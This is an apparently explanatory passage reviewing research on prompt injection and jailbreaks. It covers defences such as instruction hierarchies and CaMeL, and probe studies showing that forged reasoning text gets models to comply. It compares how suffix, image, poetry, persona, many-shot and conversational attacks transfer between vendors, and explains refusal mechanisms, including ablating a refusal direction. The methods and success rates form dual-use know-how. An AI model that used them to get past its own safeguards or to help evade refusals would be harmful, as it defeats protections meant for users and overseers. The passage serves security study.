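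David C therefore prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix such a program by making it check whose authority it is acting on. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no such fix for it. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, though this is an expert's judgement about current models and not a proof.

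David C therefore assumes that an attacker may gain control of whatever the model can do, and recommends using ordinary software outside the model to restrict its abilities. He repeats a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads mail from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't use. David C distrusts filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. He suggests that if the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

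### Attempts to build the boundary

The most direct approach is to train a model to rank its instructions. Developers label each stretch of text by role, such as system, user or tool (an outside source, such as a web page the model has opened). They then train the model to give the system prompt priority over the user and to treat tool output only as information. OpenAI calls this an instruction hierarchy. Training makes the model tend to respect the ranking but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that for 22 months, until July 2024, a short command to disregard earlier instructions was enough to override system prompts on OpenAI's leading models, and that jailbreaks continued to exploit the confusion between system and user text after OpenAI introduced the hierarchy.

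Other researchers have tried to make the label harder to miss. StruQ reserves special separators for the trusted program, removes imitations of them from the data, and trains the model to ignore commands in the data section. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that ignores an injected command over the one that obeys it. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. ASIDE changes the model's architecture to rotate those numbers for every token of data, so that the same word has a different internal form as data than as an instruction.

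These methods can guarantee that the label is correct, because trusted software applies it, but not that the model acts on it. Their developers report little or no loss of ordinary usefulness. However, low attack success rates in a developer's own tests are a poor guide to what a determined person can do. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites experiments in which people and attack programs that adapt to the defence came close to 100 percent success against models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests.

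CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, comes much closer to a parameterised query. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values, such as a date or an address. Conventional software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values against a security policy before any action. An email can supply a false date, but it can't add a step to the program, just as a bank customer's name can't add a clause to a parameterised query.

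This guarantee holds whatever the email contains, provided that the policy is right. It covers the system's actions but not the accuracy of what it writes, so an injected line in a document could still distort a summary of that document. CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, it completed 77 percent, against 84 percent for a system without the defence. In the same year, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described a family of design patterns that rely on similar restrictions. In one of them, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything from outside. All these designs reduce flexibility, because an assistant that stops web pages from changing its plan can't adapt even when a page contains a good reason to.

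### How models judge whose text they are reading

Ye and colleagues asked why labels inside the model work so poorly. When a model obeys a command from a web page, it may have identified the source and obeyed anyway, or it may have failed to identify the source, and its output looks the same in both cases.

To tell them apart, the researchers took neutral passages from the web and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, tool, the assistant's reply, and the chain of thought (the reasoning some models write out before answering). They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify which markers surrounded a token from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on the model.

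Next they applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, it gave tokens from the model's chain of thought an 85 percent probability of being chain of thought. The probability was 83 percent when the researchers deleted all the markers and 85 percent when they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers. The writing style had the same internal effect as the markers and overrode them when the two conflicted. In 200 real conversations on each of four models, text written in a user's style still registered as 76 to 88 percent user text after the researchers marked it as tool output.

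A system prompt's authority depended on its position in the sequence. Text registered less as system text the later it appeared, and inserting system markers had no effect. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains an older finding that models give longer system prompts less weight.

The researchers also measured how much this confusion helps an attacker. They added text in the style of a model's own reasoning to 313 harmful requests from a standard test set and tried them on six OpenAI models from 2025. The plain requests and ordinary jailbreaks had succeeded 0 to 4 percent of the time. With the imitation reasoning, the rate was above 80 percent on three models and between 17 and 52 percent on the three versions of GPT-5. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60 percent against 63 percent). When the researchers kept the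 argument but rewrote it in a different style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

The probe's reading also predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 such attempts, the success rate rose from 9 percent for the group that least resembled chain of thought internally to 90 percent for the group that most resembled it. In 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak a file using a planted web page, the success rate rose from 2 to 70 percent as the command registered more strongly as user text.

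The rewriting experiment is the best evidence that style makes the attacks work, because it changes the style and keeps the argument. The evidence for the internal explanation is more limited, since Ye and colleagues probed four models of moderate size and their method assumes that each role corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. If they are right, models mostly resist prompt injection by recognising familiar attacks, and each unfamiliar one needs its own training. But their result leaves more hope of a cure than the argument of David C, who regards the missing boundary as part of what a language model is. They treat it as a defect in how current models represent roles, which better training or a different architecture might correct, and they offer the probe as a way to check whether a proposed defence has corrected it.

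### Why a boundary would not stop most jailbreaks

If a model never mistook a web page for its user, prompt injection would lose its main mechanism. Most jailbreaks would keep theirs, because in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The attacker's message arrives through the channel the developer wants the model to follow, but it asks for something the developer has forbidden.

An attacker can also misuse a database without SQL injection, as OWASP points out, if a website lets him replace a value he is allowed to use with one he isn't. If he typed in another customer's name, even a perfectly parameterised query would return that customer's balance. To prevent this, programmers add an authorisation check, which tests whether the user may see the row. They forget these checks too (missing authorisation ranks fourth on MITRE's 2025 list), but they can write them because users, tables and rows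 have exact names. Nobody can write a comparable rule against helping with a weapon, because the request can take any wording and the dangerous content may be spread over several innocent-looking questions.

Williams-King and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to list tools for breaking into a car. It refused, and refused again when they asked in Japanese. When they asked in Japanese for an answer in English, it listed a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver. This is one anecdote, and their Japanese question was actually about damaging a car, but it illustrates a jailbreak in which no part of the message is disguised as a system prompt or as the model's own words. The researchers suspect that safety training had included refusals in each language, but none where the request was in one language and the refusal in the other.

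Nor would CaMeL help. It protects the user's plan from outsiders, so if the user's plan is the harmful thing, it will protect that.

Some jailbreaks do depend on a false identity, and a boundary would help against those. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, forged reasoning supplied by the user got the model to answer forbidden requests, so it was a jailbreak. Other users imitate a system prompt that relaxes the rules, or paste in an invented conversation in which the assistant has already complied many times. A model that reliably identified its own words would give such text no more weight than any other claim by a user. The fall from 61 to 10 percent gives an idea of how much an attacker could lose, although it comes from changing the text and not from a working boundary.

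Ye and colleagues say that jailbreaking is broader than impersonation. In a jailbreak that escalates gradually, the earlier replies that help it succeed are ones the model actually gave. A user who sets up a fictional scene is openly speaking as the user. It isn't clear what share of successful jailbreaks relies on impersonation, and the share probably changes as developers train against particular methods. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also write the system prompt and the role markers, so a boundary between roles doesn't restrain them.

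SQL injection is therefore a good comparison for prompt injection, except when it comes to the cure. It is a worse comparison for jailbreaking, because only some jailbreaks involve text that passes for something it isn't.

### What would the equivalent of a memory-safe language be?

Williams-King and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, look at a different security problem, memory errors in C and C++. Programs in these languages can read and write memory with few checks, which leads to buffer overflows that attackers can build on until they control the machine. They attribute about 70 percent of all vulnerabilities reported each year to errors of this kind. That figure is hard to reconcile with MITRE's 2025 list, where the top four weaknesses are of other kinds, but the class is certainly large, and decades of defences for C and C++ have not eliminated it.

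Switching to another language does get rid of it. Python checks every array position as the program runs. Rust's compiler rejects code that might break the memory rules, unless the programmer explicitly labels it "unsafe". Unlike parameterised queries, these protections don't depend on the programmer remembering to use them. But moving a large C or C++ codebase to a memory-safe language can take years, according to Help Net Security.

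Williams-King and colleagues conclude that defenders should change the conditions that favour attackers, rather than keep trying to win an arms race under them. They see today's safety training as a late addition to a model that has already learned from everything else, and compare it with the internet's routing system. Its designers included no check on who was announcing a route, so networks could divert each other's traffic, sometimes by accident, and engineers have been adding protection ever since.

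For prompt injection, the equivalent design change is fairly easy to identify, and the paper gives it as a strict separation of instructions from data. CaMeL achieves a version of this outside the model. An equivalent for jailbreaks is much harder to find, and the paper turns to proposals for AI systems with mathematical guarantees. In one, a model would have to supply a proof that its action is harmless, and a small, simple program would check the proof. The check would work however the model had reached its answer and however capable it was. In another, which Bengio favours, the system would estimate the probability that an action causes harm and hold back if the estimate was too high. This approach gives up certainty but doesn't require an exact definition of harm.

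The comparison with Rust is weaker here. A compiler can check that every access stays inside its array without knowing what the program is for, but whether an answer will help someone hurt people depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. A proof checker needs a formal statement to check, and Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems worth proving involve things like human intentions, which nobody knows how to state formally.

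A cruder redesign would need no definition. It would keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that a jailbreak could expose less of it. This would be closer to a memory-safe language, which removes unsafe operations instead of just forbidding them. But doctors, chemists and security engineers would lose the same knowledge, and a capable model might work some of it out from what was left.

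## Do the same jailbreaks work on different vendors' models?

Some jailbreaks have worked on models from every vendor in a test, while others have worked on one size of a company's model and failed on another. Researchers use the word "transfer" to discuss both results, and it covers at least three different findings.

In text transfer, the same input works unchanged on another company's model. In template transfer, the attacker keeps a pattern, such as a character for the model to play, but adjusts the wording or length for the new model. In idea transfer, only the general approach carries over, such as escalating a conversation step by step, and the attacker develops a new conversation for each model.

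A jailbreak whose exact text works on several vendors' models most resembles one flaw shared by many products, like the Bluetooth flaw of 2019. If only the idea behind the jailbreak carries over, that may show only that the companies use similar methods with similar gaps, much as two browsers can each have their own buffer overflow. It is harder to interpret a case where the text fails on another model, because an exploit may depend on details of its target that are unrelated to the underlying flaw, as some of the Spectre tests did.

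### Suffixes and images computed on open models

The best-known case of text transfer comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Vendors have since replaced every commercial model it involved. The researchers wrote the attacks with a program that placed a string of 20 tokens after a harmful request, then repeatedly swapped tokens for others that made the model more likely to open its reply by agreeing. This search requires access to the model's parameters, so they ran it on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight models, with 25 harmful requests at once. They then added the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent them to commercial models whose parameters they couldn't see.

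| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 Instant (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of three short suffixes, or all three joined together, got a harmful answer. Because PaLM 2's answers varied, the researchers tried each request eight times and counted a success if any of the eight answers complied. Claude 2 gave harmful answers to about eight of the 388 requests. Anthropic's earlier model was about as vulnerable as GPT-4, so the vendor alone was a poor guide to how vulnerable a model was.

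Small changes could make a failed attack work. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 had refused, and nearly all of the reworded requests succeeded. The team also occasionally succeeded against Claude 2 after first getting the model to play a word game. After these changes, the suffix was only one part of an attack template.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested the suffixes on 13 open models. (In the title, "universal" means that a suffix works on other models, not that it unlocks many requests.) The researchers computed three new suffixes on each of three groups of source models from the 2023 study, then measured how far each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. Llama-Guard, a model that detects harmful content, judged the answers. The average rise was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions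 of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, which had all gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Some of the suffixes worked on MPT and Guanaco, which had not gone through this training. Suffixes computed on either the smaller or the larger Llama 2 chat model failed on the other.

The two papers' findings differ less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, although they saw little to GPT-4. They also used stricter criteria. They counted transfer as consistent only if suffixes from one group of source models worked on most other models, and they counted the search method as reliable only if most runs produced a good suffix. They chose more varied requests, because 25 of the original ones contained the word "bomb", and they replaced the 2023 test for success, which they considered brittle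 because it matched set phrases in the reply. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), makes the milder claim that suffixes are "not consistently transferable".

The larger Llama 2 model largely resisted this attack method even when the suffixes were computed directly on it, which raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 points on average. The zeros are therefore not evidence that each model had a separate flaw.

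Image attacks are a better example of models sharing a weakness without sharing an exploit. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 open models that accept images along with text. They adjusted an image's pixels until one model answered a wide range of harmful requests, then showed the same image to the others. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how helpful the answers were. The image always jailbroke the model it was optimized against, in fewer than 500 search steps, whether or not that model's language component had been safety-trained. It had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision component or the same language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

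The attack transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models started from identical parameters and one received additional training data, the picture raised the second model's score from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the first. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. After three passes instead of one, the model scored about 40 percent, not far above the 30 percent it scored without an attack.

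Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out transferable images, and later work supports their caution. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier failures to a search that fitted images too closely to the model under attack, and reports significantly better transfer from a search designed to avoid this. Zou and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with text suffixes, which transferred less well when the search ran too long.

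### Poems written for no model in particular

Attacks in ordinary language don't have this problem, because they aren't tuned to one model's parameters. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian for *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025). Each poem expressed a harmful request through metaphor and ended with an explicit instruction. The researchers sent all 20 to each of 25 models from nine vendors. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and five people checked a sample of 600. On average, 62 percent of the answers were unsafe.

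The two most effective poems, on code injection and password cracking, each worked on 21 of the 25 models, and the least effective worked on six. No vendor had more than five models in the test, so every poem worked on models from more than one vendor. An average success rate wouldn't show this, because two models that can each be jailbroken by half the poems might be vulnerable to different halves.

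Results varied widely between individual models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe answers. The three Claude models' rates of unsafe answers ranged from 10 to 45 percent.

To find out whether the effect depended on skilful writing, the researchers had a model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard test set into verse. They could then compare each poem with its prose original:

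| Vendor | Unsafe answers to prose | Unsafe answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Every vendor's rate rose, by 62 percentage points at DeepSeek and 3 at Anthropic. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, resisted verse slightly better than prose. Bisconti and colleagues call the weakness systemic. Their figures support that in that the same verse gets through at many companies, but the last two vendors kept most of it out. The researchers found that a model's vendor predicted its susceptibility better than its size did, and that closed models had no consistent advantage over open-weight ones.

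DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse, helped judge the answers and was one of the models tested in this experiment. The other two judges were also tested. The human check makes biased judging less of a worry. A model might also understand its own verse unusually well, but DeepSeek-R1's rate of 67.6 percent was lower than the rates of DeepSeek's two other models.

Press reports gave a different number of models. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article from May 2026, reports that researchers in Italy used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems. The figure probably comes from the same laboratory's follow-up, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 models but used no verse. It disguised harmful requests in five other styles, including a theological debate, bureaucratic prose and a stream-of-consciousness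 memoir, and asked the model to interpret the text.

The direct versions of these requests succeeded 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 36.8 to 64.7 percent for the disguised versions, depending on the style. All 31 models gave some unsafe answers, at rates ranging from 9.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The rates varied even more for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two Claude models gave no unsafe answers to these requests, while DeepSeek V3.2 answered unsafely 90.7 percent of the time.

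### Templates and adaptive conversations

A many-shot jailbreak prompt contains a long invented conversation in which the assistant keeps complying with harmful requests. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) reports that prompts with hundreds of example exchanges worked on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which come from four vendors. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently.

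According to the conference version of *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, the attack's effectiveness follows a power law up to hundreds of examples. If $n$ is the number of examples and $p$ the probability of the harmful answer, the relationship has roughly the form

$$-\log p \approx C\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants fitted to the data. The left-hand side is large when the model is unlikely to comply, and each doubling of $n$ shrinks it by the same proportion.

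Many-shot jailbreaking is template transfer, because the attacker has to fit the number of examples to the model. Llama 2 could read only 4,096 tokens at once, which limited how many examples it could take. The study shows the same trend in several vendors' models, but it is less useful for comparing their success rates, because the percentage curve in *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's own summary of the work, covers only Claude 2.0.

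Persona attacks ask a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write these prompts and raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23 to 42.5 percent.

Personas still worked three years later, though much better on some models than on others. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking company Cisco, tested five strategies on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The attacker could change its approach after each reply, so the results measure how well each strategy transfers between models, not how well exact prompts do. Personas succeeded most often, at 29.9 percent on average, and gradual escalation least often, at 20.0 percent. For each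 strategy, the success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

Across all strategies, success rates ranged from 7.9 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Grok's rate fell to 43.5 percent with reasoning on, so a large difference between vendors may partly reflect the settings the testers used. These rates are per attack, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks, so a persistent user's chance of succeeding at least once may be higher.

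Cisco also sent each model the same 2,006 single prompts, which comes closer to testing whether the same text works on different models. The prompts succeeded least often on Claude Opus 4.5 (2.2 percent) and most often on Amazon's Nova Micro (64.9 percent). Conley and Chang don't say how often the same prompt worked on several models, and their averages can't show this, unlike the results for individual poems.

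The ranking changed when the attacker could adapt. The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7 percent on single prompts to 24.7 percent in conversations, and for Gemini 3 Pro it rose from 18.1 to 73.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 11.2 percent in conversations. All three Amazon models resisted conversations better than single prompts. The two tests differed in more than the number of turns, but a model that refuses nearly every familiar prompt can evidently still fail when an attacker reworks the same approach.

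Cisco has found similar weaknesses in other tests. Its earlier study of open-weight models reported success rates of up to 92.78 percent in conversations, according to Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models*. The Spokesman-Review reports that a 2025 test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania cost less than $50. In that test, prompts about misinformation worked every time on models from Meta and DeepSeek and more than 80 percent of the time on models from Google and OpenAI.

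A July 2026 news report made Cisco's results sound more uniform than they were. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline gives a success rate of 88 percent, which matches the highest figure in Cisco's May report, but that figure is for Grok and covers all topics. The highest figure in the May report for any OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model is 73.4 percent.

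Older attacks are much less effective on some newer models, including the OpenAI models that Ye and colleagues tested. But familiar techniques still worked on some of the 15 models Cisco tested. Across all 15, single prompts that used impersonation succeeded 37.5 percent of the time, and those that used mild rewording succeeded 29.2 percent of the time.

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

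Researchers have more reason to publish an attack that broke ten companies' models than one that broke only one. The failed image attacks are a rare exception. Researchers also select prompts within a study. The poetry paper calls its hand-written poems the "Top 20", which suggests the researchers chose them from a larger set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to those poems 45 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for the automated verse, although the topics also differed. Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates in its test set, and warns that its results don't estimate how often such failures happen in real use.

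Selection can also make attacks look weaker than they are. The Spokesman-Review reports that some people keep new jailbreaks private so that vendors won't block them. Meade and colleagues point out that vendors may have quietly patched closed models against published suffixes. A public attack that fails today may have worked on the same service before such a patch.

The studies judged answers by different standards. Galisai and colleagues told their judges to classify an answer as unsafe when in doubt. Bisconti and colleagues counted any willing engagement with a harmful request. Cisco used the labels from its testing system without rechecking them. So comparing two vendors within one study is more reliable than comparing one vendor's scores across studies. Cisco and the poetry researchers also tested models without the extra filters that a finished product may have.

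A model can comply without giving the attacker anything useful. Meade and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens, which is enough to see whether a model has agreed to help but not whether its instructions would work. Schaeffer and colleagues had a judge model consider helpfulness as well as harm. This is closer to measuring what an attacker wants, but the judge model's assessment doesn't prove that the instructions work.

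A failed attack can also be misleading, because the model may not have understood the prompt. When Zou and colleagues joined their suffixes together, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the request and asked what the user meant. Bisconti and colleagues suspect that some small models resist poetry partly because they can't work out the request in the poem. If so, their resistance reflects limited ability, and a more capable successor could be easier to attack.

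Because the judges and requests differed, the ranges below are more reliable within a row than between rows.

| Attack | Kind of transfer | Models | Range of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed suffixes, Zou and colleagues | Text | Five commercial models from three vendors | 2.1% (Claude 2) to 86.6% (GPT-3.5), using any of four suffixes |
| Computed suffixes, Meade and colleagues | Text | 13 open models | No average rise on three preference-trained models; some transfer to MPT and Guanaco |
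| Computed images, Schaeffer and colleagues | Same image | More than 40 open vision-language models | Little or none between different models; 40–60% between some near-twins |
| Hand-written poems, Bisconti and colleagues | Text | 25 models from nine vendors | 0% (GPT-5 nano) to 100% (Gemini 2.5 Pro); average 62% |
| Automated verse, Bisconti and colleagues | Text | The same 25 models | 5.2% (Anthropic) to 72.0% (DeepSeek) by vendor; average 43% |
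| Five other literary styles, Galisai and colleagues | Text | 31 models | 9.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 81.0% (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) |
| Fixed single prompts, Conley and Chang | Text, overlap between models not reported | 15 closed models from five vendors | 2.2% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 64.9% (Nova Micro) |
| Many-shot prompts, Anil and colleagues | Template | Five models from four vendors | Worked on all five; success grew with the number of examples |
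| Automated personas, Shah and colleagues | Template | GPT-4 | 42.5%, against 0.23% without a persona |
| Adaptive conversations, Conley and Chang | Idea | 15 closed models from five vendors | 7.9% (Nova 2 Lite) to 88.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning) |

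## What common cause could make jailbreaks transfer?

Rival companies train their models separately, so when one poem gets past 21 of 25 models, the models must have something in common. It could be the architecture, since nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, one design of neural network. It could be the training process, since companies take new models through much the same steps. Or it could be the data, since models may learn from the same web pages or from the output of a competitor's model.

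The cause affects how long the problem will last. A flaw in the architecture would remain until someone replaced the architecture. Better training might remove a flaw in training, and copied flaws would become rarer if companies worked more independently.

### Two gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation. It proposes two weaknesses in safety training and tests whether attacks designed around them work.

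"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one weakness competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a user can set these goals against each other. For example, the user can tell the model to open its reply with a particular cheerful phrase. The model has learned to obey harmless instructions like this, and once a reply starts so eagerly, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. On GPT-4 this worked for seven of 32 harmful requests, compared with two when the prescribed opening was a plain greeting. Rules that banned the usual wording of a refusal worked for eight requests, and the opposite rules worked for none.

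The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a huge range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so its safety training doesn't cover some of its abilities. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a code that represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned the code during its general training and answered about a third of the harmful requests written in it. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read them.

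| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Several techniques combined | Did not work | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is the proportion of the 32 requests that got an on-topic answer, regardless of quality. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. Differences in the companies' refusal examples therefore determined which attacks worked, but each model was still vulnerable to other attacks.

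Wei and colleagues called jailbreaks "inherent to how models are currently trained", which blames the training and leaves the architecture out of it. They didn't expect larger models to solve the problem. To show why, they pointed to the training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In simplified form, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)].$$

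Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$. It is higher for replies that people prefer, including proper refusals. The middle term penalises the model for straying from $\pi_0$, the model it started as, and the last term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text $z$ well. These two terms, weighted by $\beta$ and $\gamma$, pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour, and on some prompts that pull can outweigh the reward for refusing. Adding data and parameters doesn't change the formula. Wei and colleagues thought a full solution might require teaching human values from the start of training instead of adding them at the end.

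They inferred their account of the Base64 attack from the models' behaviour, because they could not see how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained those models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses mismatched generalisation to explain why a model that resists several techniques one at a time may fail when an attacker combines them.

### Refusal inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for the cause directly. While a transformer reads, it represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), averaged these vectors over harmful requests, averaged them over harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction $r$ in the space of possible vectors. They then removed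 that direction from everything the model computed, replacing each vector $v$ with

$$v' = v - (\hat r \cdot v)\,\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely lost the ability to refuse. Adding the direction had the reverse effect and made the models refuse harmless instructions.

An ordinary user can't edit a model's internal vectors, so this isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense. But it shows that a small internal change can make a model comply instead of refusing. Very different jailbreaks could work the same way, since any prompt that moves the vectors far enough along one direction could have the same effect. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found support for this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, where they extracted a vector from the model's activity under one class of jailbreak and used it to weaken jailbreaks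 of other classes with quite different content.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each produce refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, from requests that break a safety policy to requests that the model lacks the ability to fulfil, and found a different direction for each. However, pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core that all the refusals share.

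*Minionese* also describes a result that matters more for whether jailbreaks can be fixed. Zhao and colleagues found that a model registers harmfulness separately from its decision to refuse, and that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still registers the request as harmful. In those cases the safety training did cover the request, but recognizing the harm didn't lead to a refusal, which looks like something developers could repair.

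### Suffixes and the first words of a reply

Computed suffixes exploit another weakness of refusal, which researchers call shallow alignment. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If something gets the model past those tokens, such as an opening prefilled with words of agreement, the model will often go on to give the harmful answer.

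Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a suffix acts on the role markers just before the reply, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These markers, like other tokens, draw information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers computed 1,200 suffixes for a small version of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 and tried them on 741 harmful requests. When they stopped the markers from drawing information from the suffix, nearly every successful jailbreak failed. Most attacks still failed when the researchers also started the reply with words of agreement. Copying the markers' attention output from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed.

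In a successful attack, the suffix supplied nearly all of the information that the markers took in at some layers, and the harmful request supplied very little. So at the point where the reply began, the request itself had almost no influence. Suffixes that dominated the markers more strongly also tended to work on more kinds of request, with a correlation of 0.55. (That is universality across requests. The experiment didn't measure transfer to other models.)

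Hand-written jailbreaks didn't dominate the markers nearly as much, which counts against a single mechanism behind all jailbreaks. Both findings could hold if different attacks affect the same refusal machinery in different ways. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* connects the suffixes to that machinery. One of the three properties it found to correlate with successful transfer is how strongly the request without the suffix activates the model's refusal direction.

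Nobody needs a model whose safety training affects only the first few words of a reply, and researchers have tried to fix this. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that it would learn to recover from a bad start. Ben-Tov and colleagues changed how the model runs, without retraining it. They weakened the strongest 1 percent of the attention links from the user's text to the markers, cutting each to a tenth of its strength. On a set of prompts where suffixes had worked 60 percent of the time, the success rate fell to 9 percent on Gemma 2, 16 percent on Qwen 2.5 and 24 percent on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by between 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points.

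That is a large gain for a small loss, but the attacker in this test used existing suffixes and didn't look for new ones that would survive the change. A defence aimed at unusually dominant suffixes also does little against jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Many-shot jailbreaks rely on an ability that users want, which is learning from examples in the prompt. If a person shows a model three invoices copied into a table, it will copy the fourth in the same way without further training. An invented conversation full of harmful answers can likewise teach the model to give another harmful answer.

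The power law that Anil and colleagues fitted to these attacks, $-\log p \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$, relates the probability $p$ of a harmful answer to the number $n$ of examples. Taking logarithms again gives

$$\log(-\log p) \approx \log C - \alpha \log n,$$

which is a straight line if the axes are scaled to match. Its height depends on $C$, which reflects how reluctant the model is to begin with. Its slope depends on $\alpha$, which reflects how quickly the model learns from each further example.

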